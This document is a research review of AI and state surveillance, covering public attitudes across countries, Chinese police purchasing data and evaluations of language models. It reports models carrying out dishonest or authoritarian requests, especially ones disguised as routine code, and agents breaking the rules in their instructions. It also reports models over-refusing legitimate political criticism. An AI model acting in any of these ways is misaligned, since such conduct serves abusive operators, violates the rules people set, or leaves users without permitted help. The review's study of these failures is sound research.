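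Respondents also described face recognition as ending anonymity in public. A respondent in the Philippines said the government could find out anyone's identity without permission. A Russian respondent expected AI to locate any person anywhere and follow their entire route.

People were more divided about what the state would do with this knowledge. Many saw using AI against crime as a benefit. One Australian approved of police using face recognition to follow criminals, but objected to its use on people going about their "normal legal life". Others suspected that the government was using crime as a pretext to collect data it wanted for other reasons.

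The people with the darkest fears described governments using AI to control the population. A Brazilian wrote, "They're going to use AI to predict and control the behavior of the population." A Kenyan objected to machines calculating how much of a risk each person poses to the country, and a Japanese respondent expected dictatorships to use AI to identify potential political crimes. Several people mentioned George Orwell's *1984* or China's social credit system and feared their own countries were heading the same way.

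The respondents' account is close to the one security experts give. Kelley and colleagues were struck by how coherent it was, since ordinary people's ideas about technology often contain contradictions. They did not investigate where it came from, but they noted how closely it matches the press coverage. The respondents may have worked it out for themselves or repeated what they had read. By 2021, people were giving this account in Brazil and Kenya as well as in the United States.

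Respondents said much less about how to stop states from using AI for control. Some wanted new laws, and others hoped for careful design or better security technology. A few doubted that regulation would help, because its effect depends on the government that writes it. One South Korean respondent said, "I can't trust the humans in charge of it."

None of the respondents quoted in the paper mentions courts or warrants. Americans favour limiting surveillance to criminal suspects when a pollster offers them that option, but this limit doesn't seem to be the first thing they think of.

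### Differences between countries

The share of people who raised surveillance or the state in 2021 ranged from 6 percent in Japan to 25 percent in the United States. The shares differ partly because people in some countries wrote more about privacy of any kind. The last column of the table adjusts for this by dividing the first figure by the share of respondents who gave any negative answer or mentioned any of the four themes.

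| Country | Raised surveillance or the state | Gave any negative answer or raised any theme | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 77% | 32% |
| Australia | 20% | 66% | 30% |
| Germany | 15% | 45% | 33% |
| Kenya | 14% | 75% | 19% |
| Brazil | 13% | 57% | 23% |
| South Korea | 10% | 54% | 19% |
| Philippines | 9% | 68% | 13% |
| China | 8% | 58% | 14% |
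| Russia | 8% | 42% | 19% |
| Japan | 6% | 46% | 13% |

Germans are as preoccupied with surveillance as Americans. A quarter of the Germans answered "don't know" or something similar, which lowers the first figure, but a third of those who expressed a worry mentioned surveillance or the state. Russia also rises to the level of South Korea and Kenya when only people who expressed a worry are counted. Kelley and colleagues noticed that the Russians particularly emphasized government surveillance, and one wrote that "everybody will be under the state's microscope".

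China stays near the bottom. Fifty-eight percent of Chinese respondents expressed some worry, the same as the average for all ten countries, so they were not reluctant to complain. A third wrote about the exposure of personal details, slightly more than average, but they rarely connected it with surveillance or the state. One who did expected that "a few people or the government" would control everyone's data.

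Japan is a democracy and scored even lower, so authoritarian rule probably doesn't explain this. The December 2025 interviews support that conclusion. In Western Europe, 17 percent of interviewees raised surveillance or privacy, the highest share of any region Anthropic singles out, while East Asia had the lowest at 7 percent. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so most of the East Asian interviewees probably live in democracies such as Japan and South Korea. The East Asian interviewees worried more about losing the ability to think for themselves.

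Acceptance of face recognition can depend on who is using it. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) reports a survey of internet users in four countries, conducted in August and September 2019. In China, 67 percent accepted the use of face recognition in general, compared with 50 percent in the United Kingdom, 48 percent in the United States and 38 percent in Germany. When the question specified use by the government, acceptance fell to 51 percent in China, 42 percent in the United Kingdom and 37 percent in the United States, and stayed at 38 percent in Germany. The gap between China and the United States shrank from 19 points to 14.

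Most respondents in that survey expected face recognition to increase surveillance. But convenience and security mattered more to them, and people who thought the technology improved security were much more likely to accept it. In China, respondents who expected more surveillance were less accepting of the technology.

Past experience of a police state made no visible difference. In the former East Germany, where the secret police had kept files on a large part of the population, 40 percent accepted face recognition, against 37 percent in the former West. With only 172 respondents in the East, this gap could easily be due to chance. Many of them would also have been too young to remember the old regime, since it had collapsed thirty years earlier and the survey covered people aged 18 to 65.

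All these surveys used online samples, which are least representative in poorer countries. Two-thirds of the Chinese respondents in the 2021 survey had a university degree. The 2019 figures also predate the spread of language models and the pandemic, when China tracked its citizens' movements by phone. They are better evidence that people distinguish between uses of a technology than of what people in any country think today.

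### Why people in an autocracy may express little fear

People under an authoritarian government may report little fear of surveillance for at least three reasons: they are afraid but keep quiet, they trust the government, or they think the surveillance does them more good than harm. Open-ended questions are especially bad at separating these reasons because a cautious respondent can leave the government out without lying, for example by writing about hackers instead.

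Political scientists use list experiments to estimate how many people are hiding their views. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) ran several with 1,602 Chinese internet users between April and June 2018. One randomly chosen group saw a list of four items (neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police) and reported how many they trusted, without saying which. Another group saw the same list with the central government added. The difference between the two groups' averages gives an estimate of the share of people who trust the government, without revealing any individual's opinion of it. If the first group trusted 2.0 items on average and the second 2.8, for example, about 80 percent of people trust the government.

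When the researchers asked directly, 90.4 percent of respondents said they trusted the central government. The list experiment estimated the true figure at 76.7 percent, so about one person in seven said they trusted it but did not. The gap for local government was only about five points. Two earlier online list experiments cited by Nicholson and Huang found gaps of 25 and 28 points for the central government or national leaders, while an older face-to-face survey found a gap of only 4 points.

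Respondents concealed their views more on a more sensitive subject, China's abolition of its presidential term limit in March 2018, just before the survey. Of the people who gave an opinion when asked directly, 59.6 percent supported the change, but the estimate from the list experiment was about 37 percent. The margin of error is wide enough that a majority may have supported it.

Not all of this concealment comes from fear. Nicholson and Huang also measured how much people adjust their behaviour to make a good impression. People who do this a lot were more likely to exaggerate their trust in the central government, which suggests that expressing distrust is partly a matter of bad manners. They were no more likely than others to exaggerate their support for abolishing the term limit, so fear is a more likely explanation there.

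These experiments asked about politics in general, not AI. As a rough guide, if Chinese respondents overstated their acceptance of government face recognition by the same 14 points as their trust in the central government, real acceptance in 2019 would have been about 37 percent, the same as in the United States. The true adjustment could be larger or smaller, but concealment on a realistic scale would erase the difference between the two countries. List experiments may also miss some concealment, because people who think officials are monitoring the survey may not feel safe giving even a number.

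Still, most of the trust remained in the list experiment, and other evidence suggests that this trust affects how people see surveillance. In the 2019 survey, 60 percent of Chinese respondents accepted face recognition run by the central government, but only 17 percent accepted it from private companies. Americans accepted the two at similar rates, 35 and 30 percent. Sixth Tone's *User Concerns Over Facial Recognition High, China Survey Says* describes a poll by a newspaper's think tank in which 80 percent of respondents worried about the technology's effect on privacy, chiefly that someone would misuse the data. People in China do worry about privacy, but many seem to see the state as a protector. One Chinese respondent in the 2021 survey predicted that people would keep their privacy because "the state will control AI".

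People's perception of the benefits also matters, as does their knowledge of the harms. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) tested this in spring 2023 with 2,133 mostly young internet users in China. All of them read that digital surveillance helps catch criminals and had helped control the pandemic. Some also read that the state uses it to monitor citizens and suppress dissent, with examples taken from Chinese state media. In one example, officials had used pandemic health codes, which determined who could travel, to keep people from withdrawing their money from banks.

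Participants then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). Cameras in public places averaged about 3.35 and cameras in residential areas 3.3. Tracking people's location through their phones averaged about 2.7, and analysing their conversations, posts, searches and purchases about 2.2, which leans towards opposition. Reading about both monitoring and repression lowered support for public cameras by about 0.1 points and for location tracking by about 0.3.

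Those effects are small, so ignorance of repression explains only a little of the support for cameras. In the ratings, many participants told a survey company that they opposed a form of state surveillance, so caution had not silenced them completely. They most opposed the monitoring of what people say and do on their phones, which language models have made much cheaper.

Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, argues that digital surveillance offends people less than human spying because no person intrudes on their private lives. In an experiment with college students in two regions of China, Xu varied what they read about how the state conducts surveillance. Digital surveillance was less likely than in-person surveillance to undermine their trust in one another. This makes sense, since being watched through a phone gives people no reason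 to wonder which friend is an informant. If the result holds more widely, a government that replaces its informants with software will face less public anger as well as lower costs.

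## Experiments on people who are watched and on machines that take orders

Fear of AI surveillance rests partly on the claims that surveillance discourages lawful speech and reading, and that machines will carry out orders that human staff would refuse. Most research on the first claim predates language models and concerns the NSA, while most research on the second dates from 2025 and 2026.

### Speaking up after a reminder

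In *Under Surveillance* (2016), the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff tested whether surveillance strengthens the "spiral of silence", the tendency of people to keep quiet when they believe most others disagree with them. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, 255 participants saw a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against ISIS in Iraq. Some, chosen at random, had first read a reminder that the NSA monitors what people do online. Participants then said how willing they would be to react to the post and what they thought other Americans believed about the airstrikes.

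After the reminder, people followed the majority more closely. Participants who supported surveillance became more willing to speak when they expected agreement and less willing when they expected to be in the minority. Those who merely tolerated it reacted the same way but less strongly, and together the two groups made up most of the sample. Fisher (2016) points out that people who said they had "nothing to hide" held back minority opinions more than anyone else. If that is right, polls may miss much of the chilling effect, because the people whose speech changes most are those who tell pollsters that surveillance doesn't bother them.

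The experiment is small for such a specific finding. Its 255 participants fall into six groups, based on two conditions and three attitudes to surveillance, with an average of about 43 people in each. The result also depends on what each person thought the majority believed. Stoycheff measured what people said they would do about one imaginary post, minutes after the reminder. Nobody posted anything or had anything to lose, and the effect could have worn off by the next day.

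### Reading and searching after Snowden

The Snowden disclosures of June 2013 allowed researchers to study real behaviour, because millions of people learned about NSA monitoring at the same time. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked visits to Wikipedia articles that might make a reader nervous. According to Keller, in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, the articles covered 48 terrorism-related topics from a Department of Homeland Security list. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that traffic dropped by nearly 30 percent after the disclosures, and by more for topics that survey respondents rated as especially sensitive. We would expect a larger drop for the more sensitive topics if fear was the cause.

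The main reason for doubt is that interest in terrorism follows the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many readers to these articles shortly before the disclosures, so part of the later drop may be curiosity wearing off. But Penney also found a lasting change in the trend, which is harder to explain by fading curiosity.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) studied Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. Some terms came from a list that a Homeland Security agency used to monitor social media, and about 50 were relatively neutral, according to Priceonomics. Independent raters judged how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend, which let the researchers separate fear of the government from ordinary embarrassment.

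After the disclosures, Americans searched less for terms that raters thought could cause trouble with the government. Searches for personally sensitive terms, such as "escorts", fell in other countries but not in the United States. One version of the paper reports that government-related searches fell by roughly 10 percent. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, calls the change "small but definite" and says the popular claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words was wildly exaggerated. Even a small change is notable because there were good reasons to expect none. Tucker lists several in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), including the possibility that most people took little interest in the story.

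Google's public data shows only the relative popularity of a search, so we can't tell whether many people searched slightly less or a few stopped altogether. The Wikipedia and Google studies also support each other less than they seem to, because both used Homeland Security lists and the same date. Any other change in the news that summer could have skewed both results.

Some evidence points against a large effect. Keller mentions a survey of Muslim Americans, a group with more reason than most to expect surveillance, in which most respondents knew no one who had changed their online habits. However, people who stop looking things up may not tell their friends. The quarter of Americans who told YouGov they had held back a post or message can't be compared directly with the 10 percent fall in searches, because someone who held back once in ten years counts in the poll but barely affects the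 search data.

### When software does the watching

None of these studies involved AI, and people may react differently when no human is watching, as Xu's Chinese students did. Research on American workplaces has found mixed results.

Raveendhran and Fast (2021) argue that people find tracking less unpleasant when they believe that only technology sees the results. In their account, employees dislike tracking mainly because someone might judge them, so removing the human observer makes tracking feel more like feedback than control. The belief matters even if a manager actually reads the data.

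Researchers at Cornell University reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024, after four experiments with almost 1,200 participants. In one, people on a video call thought up theme park ideas while either a research assistant or a supposed AI monitored them and then told them to try harder. More than 30 percent of the people under AI monitoring criticised the monitoring afterwards, compared with about 7 percent of those under human monitoring. People who thought an AI was watching also produced fewer ideas and felt less free to act as they chose. The researchers interpret the complaints and weaker performance as attempts to regain some of that freedom. In a call-centre scenario, the difference disappeared when the monitoring was meant to help workers improve instead of to grade them.

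The two findings fit together if people tolerate software that records them but resent software that judges them. One possible reason comes from *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025), which argues that workers' reactions depend on "decontextualization", in which a system separates what people do from the circumstances that explain it. On this reading, a state's cameras and databases might cause little anger for years, until the system starts issuing fines.

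Being monitored in an office is very different from living in a police state, though. A worker can complain or quit, and the participants in these experiments risked nothing by slacking off. Someone who fears arrest may resent an algorithm just as much and still obey it.

### Asking people and machines to cheat

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people and machines the same orders to test whether machines obey orders that people refuse. They ran a series of experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, a dice game, people reported the number they had rolled and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make more money by lying.

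When people reported their own die rolls, about 95 percent were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. Among those who did so by choosing a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, only 12 to 16 percent were honest. People who trained the machine by picking example data also cheated more than those who reported their own rolls. Neither group had to tell the machine to lie. The effect appeared whether people chose to delegate or had to, according to *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper.

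In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. One experiment used a tax game in which the agent reported income and could understate it. Participants did not always request more cheating from machines than from people, but the machines were far more likely to comply. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of fully dishonest instructions, and language models roughly 60 to 95 percent, depending on the task and the model.

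The researchers then added warnings to see whether the models would behave better. General reminders about ethics did little. A direct ban on the specific act, such as misreporting income, worked best, but even that usually reduced the cheating without ending it. A ban of this kind also requires someone to foresee the abuse and want to prevent it, and officials who are planning the abuse are unlikely to want that.

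Only a small amount of money was at stake, and the loss fell on a research budget. An official ordered to arrest journalists has much stronger moral reasons to refuse, but also much more to lose by refusing, so we can infer little from the human figure about how many officials would comply. The models, such as GPT-4, are also several generations old. I think the finding about vague goals may carry over better. A minister who tells an AI system to "reduce unrest" has not ordered anyone to break the law, and human subordinates would at least have had to work out among themselves what the minister meant.

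### Asking models to help a dictator

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that a coup has traditionally needed many human conspirators, which is why it matters whether AI systems refuse. In the most direct test, *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall gave five models 138 requests based on historical authoritarian methods, such as building a system of mass surveillance or spreading disinformation. Other AI models graded the answers from 1 to 5, and a model "resisted" if it scored at least 4, meaning that it refused or pushed back on the harmful part.

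Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. GPT-5.4 refused to build a face recognition tool for identifying protest organisers. Grok 4 designed a court reform that would end judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary".

All five models complied with almost every request when Hall disguised it as routine programming, even though the surrounding code made the purpose plain. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without comment. Claude Opus 4.6 added logging to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics. It refused only occasionally, such as when the code was for targeting dissidents. This is a serious weakness because building a government surveillance system would consist mostly of tasks like these.

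Hall later expanded the test to nine levels of difficulty and kept 103 scenarios secret so developers could not train their models on them. The table gives the results for all 20 models on 20 July 2026, which Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* copied from the project's website.

| Developer | Share of requests resisted |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 91.3%; Opus 4.7, 88.3%; Opus 4.8, 86.4%; Opus 4.6, 83.5%; Sonnet 5, 83.5% |
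| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, 91.3%; Llama 4 Maverick, 0% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, 90.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 85.4%; GPT-5.5, 82.5%; GPT-5.4, 75.7% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, 66%; Grok 4.3, 37.9%; Grok 4.20, 25.2% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 53.4% |
| Zhipu AI | GLM 5.2, 46.6% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.7 Plus, 45.6%; Qwen 3.6 Plus, 38.8% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 11.7%; DeepSeek V3.2, 1% |

Each scenario is worth about one percentage point, so the order of the top half dozen models means little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. At OpenAI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, newer models resisted more than older ones. Country of origin is a poor guide to how much a model resists. Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek models are all Chinese but scored differently, and so did Muse Spark and Llama, which come from the same company.

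Anthropic's scores may be somewhat inflated, since the company now uses the test in training as well as evaluation, according to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says only that the test inspired one of the company's own measures, which covers coup planning, election tampering and politically motivated surveillance. In about 2,600 simulated sessions covering many kinds of misconduct, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was much harder to misuse than comparable earlier models, but that it occasionally helped with extreme misuse, such as weapons development, even when the requests involved no elaborate tricks.

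These tests are useful for comparing models, but none is a sound measure of whether AI would help someone seize power. Hall's scenarios include abuses by companies as well as governments, and when the first results came out, nobody had yet checked the AI graders against human ones. Nor had anyone given the same requests to civil servants or programmers, and many human contractors would probably also fix the bug in the social credit database. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) objects more broadly that an experiment on AI agents is no evidence about coups if it leaves out politics. In past coup attempts in Ghana, for example, officers chose sides according to who they expected to win.

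### Refusing the wrong people

A model that often refuses requests does not necessarily protect citizens from the state. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested how models respond when people ask for help getting around rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. Across 19,430 answers, models gave usable help 24.6 percent of the time. They helped with 4.2 percent of comparison requests, where the rule deserved to be obeyed, so they did distinguish between the two kinds of rule. But they refused about 60 percent of requests to get around a bad rule even when the information was harmless in itself.

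The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found a similar problem with criticism of governments. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports that models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism concerning countries that restrict speech, and 14 percent for more permissive countries. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a protest flyer criticising the King of Thailand, citing the Thai law against insulting the monarchy. Other models' refusals referred to general policies against criticising named leaders, but the board could find no such policies, and the models did not apply them evenly.

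This is the opposite of what someone worried about state power would want. Officials can present a request as ordinary administration, while a dissident's request names the ruler and looks controversial. Hall raises the related difficulty that a request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could be part of a decent public service or of a system of repression, and the model often can't distinguish the two.

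### Who writes the instructions

Most of Hall's requests came from an ordinary user, but a ministry that deploys a model also writes its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes, such as submission to authority and support for harming people when an authority approves. A simple authoritarian system prompt made these attitudes much stronger, and only two of the 17 models resisted it. The test measures what models express, which may differ from what they would do, but it suggests that a model's good behaviour towards the public is weak evidence of how it would behave under a hostile operator.

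Putting a law into a model's instructions does not reliably make the model follow it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for a company. The instructions contained an environmental regulation, but suppliers who met it cost nearly twice as much as those who didn't. Models broke the rule to save money, and stating the penalty could make compliance worse, because they then weighed the fine against the savings.

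*Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* tested agents on European privacy and AI law in simulated workplaces. The best model reached 70 percent compliance, and models that anyone can download reached at most 39 percent. All 16 models also violated their own makers' usage policies, from 2 percent of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 percent for Grok 4.3. Breaking these commercial rules is much less serious than helping with a coup. Still, proposals for AI that refuses illegal orders even from its owner, such as the one that *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines, assume a respect for law that most of these models have yet to show.

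Better training could raise all of these scores without stopping a determined government. Hall concedes that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails. They may not need to, since an official needs only one obedient system, and Llama 4 Maverick and the DeepSeek models are free to download.

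## What AI surveillance has done in authoritarian states

The best evidence of how much surveillance technology helps authoritarian governments comes from China, where researchers have compared local governments' use of it with protests, arrests and public spending. Their findings suggest that it moderately helps prevent unrest. Most of this evidence concerns face recognition, cameras and databases, because the data end before language models came into wide use. Tests on language models can show whether a system would help a dictator, but not how much difference that help would make.

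### Protest and police purchases in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI and authoritarian rule strengthen each other. They collected nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and picked out about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from face recognition companies. One of these was a 2018 contract between a city police department in Heilongjiang province and a supplier for a system covering at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, they used a database that extracts events from news reports, which yielded 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

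They then followed each prefecture, an administrative area made up of a city and its surroundings, from one quarter to the next. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a figure varies), police signed roughly 0.7 more face recognition contracts than the average of 1.7 in the following quarter, an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations. One standard deviation of unrest is a large rise, about 18 events in a quarter when the average prefecture had 2.4, because a few places have most of the unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it.

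Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might still cause both the protests and the purchases. To address this, the researchers used the weather, which can affect whether people protest but is unlikely to make the police buy software. They took 18 weather measurements, such as thunder, rain and visibility, and noted whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. An algorithm chose the combinations that best predicted unrest in each prefecture. When the researchers looked only at the part of the unrest that these combinations predicted, they still found that police bought more face recognition afterward. Severe weather can also hurt the local economy, but adjusting for income and government revenue barely changed the result.

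This method gave a higher estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38, but its algorithm divides the data at random. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 100 different random divisions, the middle estimate was 0.24, so the true effect is probably closer to the original 0.2. Weather alone did not predict unrest well. It mattered mostly on days when people elsewhere in China were already protesting, so the method is less like random assignment than it first appears.

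### Whether the purchases reduced protest

Police buy more surveillance technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look as if it causes protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest rose in different prefectures when the weather made it more likely. Unrest rose less where police had already acquired a lot of face recognition technology. An extra standard deviation of this technology reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, and combining face recognition with new cameras reduced it by more than half. New cameras alone had no detectable effect, as one would expect if hardly anyone watches the footage.

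AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce unrest, so a modern or well-run local government is less likely to be the real cause. But police purchases were not random, and a department that invests heavily in face recognition may also be better at older methods, such as recruiting informants. The researchers could check some alternative explanations, including police hiring and local leaders' prospects of promotion, and neither explained the result. The simplest estimate for face recognition alone is only borderline statistically significant.

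Another weakness is the reliance on news reports. If the same police forces also got better at keeping protests out of the news, unrest would seem to fall more than it did. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

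The study also provides rare evidence from real policing on whether AI reduces the need for human cooperation. A year after buying face recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. So fewer officers can refuse orders or leak information, and those who remain have less contact with the people they help to arrest.

The companies benefited too. After winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company released about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost half. About five of these were for commercial customers. Companies with police contracts gained more than companies that worked for other public bodies in places with similar unrest, and were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. The researchers think this is because police work gives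 companies access to huge amounts of government data, such as street video, on which they can train their software.

"AI-tocracy" is named for a possible cycle in which unrest leads police to buy face recognition software, the purchases lead to better software, and the better software keeps the government in power. The paper measures every step except the last. Police who had bought more face recognition faced less unrest, but we don't know whether the improved products suppressed unrest better than the old ones did.

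### Less need to buy people off

A government that can identify its opponents may also treat everyone else worse. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) begins with the two ways a dictator can prevent rebellion, which are punishing people and giving them things they want. Punishing people at random provokes a backlash, and the people most determined to rebel are expensive to bribe and may rebel anyway. The practical choice is therefore usually between arresting particular opponents and providing benefits to the general public. To arrest opponents, the dictator must first identify them, which is hard because people who fear arrest hide their views.

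Suppose a county has 10,000 discontented residents, 100 of whom are determined enough to organise a protest. If officials can't tell which 100, they can spend 1,000 yuan per person on better clinics and pensions, for a total of 10 million yuan. This won't satisfy the organisers, but it may leave them with no followers. If surveillance identifies the organisers, and watching or jailing each one costs 20,000 yuan, the county can keep order for 2 million yuan. The other 9,900 residents then lose the better clinics and pensions.

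Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance programme that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations, and added software that searched websites for keywords. If someone on a blacklist booked a train to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras, which 660 counties and districts piloted in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Face recognition came later, so the study mostly measures what databases and cameras did before modern AI.

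The programme reached counties at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in those still waiting. After the first phase, spending on police, prosecutors and courts grew 4 to 12 percent more in counties with completed systems, depending on the method. The central government paid for most of the surveillance system, so the extra spending was largely for acting on the information collected.

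The second phase led to more arrests. Using lists of political prisoners compiled by human rights groups, Xu found that a pilot county detained about 0.1 more activists a year than it otherwise would have, a large increase given that the average county detained only 0.13. The increase remained after Xu excluded Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where political arrests are most common. By 2017, the pilot counties no longer detained more people than the others. Police may have already arrested most of the activists they could find, or activists may have learned to avoid surveillance, but it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

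Compared with other counties, those that had completed the first phase spent about 29 million yuan more on security, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Education spending did not clearly change. Budgets were growing across the country, so in most cases welfare spending grew more slowly rather than being cut. The combined shortfall in welfare and agriculture was larger than the increase in security spending, so it is difficult to explain the welfare shortfall as money simply moved to the police.

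The results for actual services are less consistent. Counties in the second phase had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds and 5 percent less grain than expected, but there was no clear effect on welfare centres or school enrolment. Harvests are also a rough measure of government generosity. The first-phase comparison may also be biased. Xu identified the counties with completed systems from awards that the ministry gave to about 40 prefectures for excellent work, and prefectures that win awards for police work may have unusually ambitious police. Spending in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

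Even so, the findings count against the hopeful view that dictators who learn more about their people through digital surveillance will respond to what those people want. If that were the main effect, welfare spending should have risen in the counties with the new systems.

### Who buys the technology abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) used company announcements and news reports to compile a list of international face recognition deals between 2008 and 2021. Among the world's 100 largest economies, China made 238 export deals with 83 countries and the United States made 211 with 57. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country. The researchers used a standard rating of political systems to separate mature democracies from the rest.

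| Exporter | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Democracies import more surveillance AI than autocracies do, mainly because they are richer and import more of everything. But after adjusting for wealth, distance and trade in other advanced technology, researchers found that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. That estimate has a wide margin of error. They found no such difference in American exports. Company ethics don't explain the contrast between the two countries, since only three of the 23 American exporters had a policy against such sales, and the pattern was similar before the first of those policies in 2018.

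Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest rose by one standard deviation. They also imported more Chinese weapons, but their imports of American surveillance AI and of other advanced technology did not rise, nor did Chinese investment in roads and buildings. Governments facing protests seem to have been seeking means of control.

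It is much less certain whether those purchases kept anyone in power. Election quality also declined in countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues interpret both as results of a government's decision to tighten control. Only one of the 21 heaviest importers later became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 others. If the imports made no difference, chance alone would produce a result this low for the heavy importers about one time in nine.

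### Xinjiang and Moscow

National averages reveal little about Xinjiang, a region in north-west China where the authorities have sent large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, to detention and re-education camps. The regional police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes how it works, drawing on leaked documents, investigations and testimony.

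The platform collects biometric and medical records, data on electricity and other utility use, locations, digital communications, and records from outside the police, such as second-hand car sales. Some of the cameras that feed it run software designed to pick out Uyghurs by their appearance. Officials add reports about residents' religious lives, including donations to mosques and preaching without permission. The system also treats emotions, facial expressions and changes in skin pores as signs of criminality.

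Whether someone is detained depends on fairly simple written rules, not on a machine-learning prediction. AI helps the police watch people, but officials set the criteria for punishment. More accurate software would not fix this, because a system that correctly detects a donation to a mosque has worked as intended. To detain people on a mass scale, the government needed a great deal of linked data and the absence of any court that could reject the rules, but it did not need advanced AI.

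Russia has used surveillance more selectively, much as Xu's theory predicts. Moscow introduced Sfera, a face recognition system in the metro, as part of an effort to modernise payment. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them preemptively, shortly before major holidays. A 2022 Russian law restricts the use of biometric data but exempts the police and security services.

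Sania and colleagues compared these two systems with four others: American licence plate readers, British police vans with face recognition, an Amsterdam programme for detecting welfare fraud, and Lavender, which the Israeli military used to recommend targets in Gaza. In both democracies and autocracies, they found that officials combined data collected for other purposes, laws had gaps, and users ignored safeguards. They conclude that the type of government does not determine whether AI supports authoritarian practices.

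The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a democracy can build the same kind of tool as an autocracy. The study covered features that make abuse easier and left those that prevent it for future work, so it was bound to make the six systems seem more alike than they are. The only one of the six to be formally shut down was in Amsterdam, where city officials ended it after audits found bias.

### Whether fear spoils the data

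Some political scientists doubt that AI gives dictators the clear view of society they want. People who fear punishment censor themselves, so a system trained on what they write learns from a false picture. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts call this the authoritarian data problem. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace warn that this can become a spiral, in which a ruler acts on misleading data, the policy frightens people further, and the next round of data seems to confirm that all is well.

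List experiments on Chinese internet users showed that they conceal their views. Xu's theory depends on this concealment, and Xu acknowledges that arresting people on the basis of surveillance may encourage more of it.

A government can get around the problem by hiding the repression. Xu suggests that it can publicise a few arrests as a warning and keep the rest quiet, so that most people don't feel watched enough to change their behaviour. There is some support for this in China, where, as Guo and Kostka note in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, the authorities largely conceal digital control and use propaganda to make it seem normal. People may also relax on their own. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that constant monitoring makes people in China more obedient at first, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk. As people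 go back to behaving normally, the government loses some obedience but collects better data about them.

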